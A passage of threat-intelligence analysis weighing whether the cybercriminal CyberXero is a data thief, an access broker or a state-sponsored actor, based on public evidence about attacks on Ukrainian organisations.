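Of the three readings, the most likely on the public evidence seems to be that CyberXero is a thief who also sells access. Data is all that CyberXero is confirmed to have taken from the Ukrainian organisations, and the automated track targeted payment data as well as access. This reading also requires less, because access sales need only be part of the business. The pure broker reading requires them to be the main part, and there is no public evidence of even one sale.

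SOCRadar has seen far more than the press has described, so its description of CyberXero as a "broker" deserves some weight. The firm may have found price lists or messages to customers that the news stories left out. Or it may have used the word loosely, to mean someone who collects a lot of access and looks likely to sell it. A single documented sale would make the case that CyberXero is a broker much stronger, particularly if the access was to a company network.

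A state customer is compatible with either of the other readings, since a broker or a thief could have one. This possibility is the hardest to rule out, because a private sale to a government would leave no advertisement and might never lead to a visible attack. But the lack of a public sale shouldn't count as evidence for it, since most criminals who never advertise access to an energy company aren't working for a government. Better evidence would be an instruction in the session logs to look for a particular substation or engineer, especially if the operator had no way to make money from that information.
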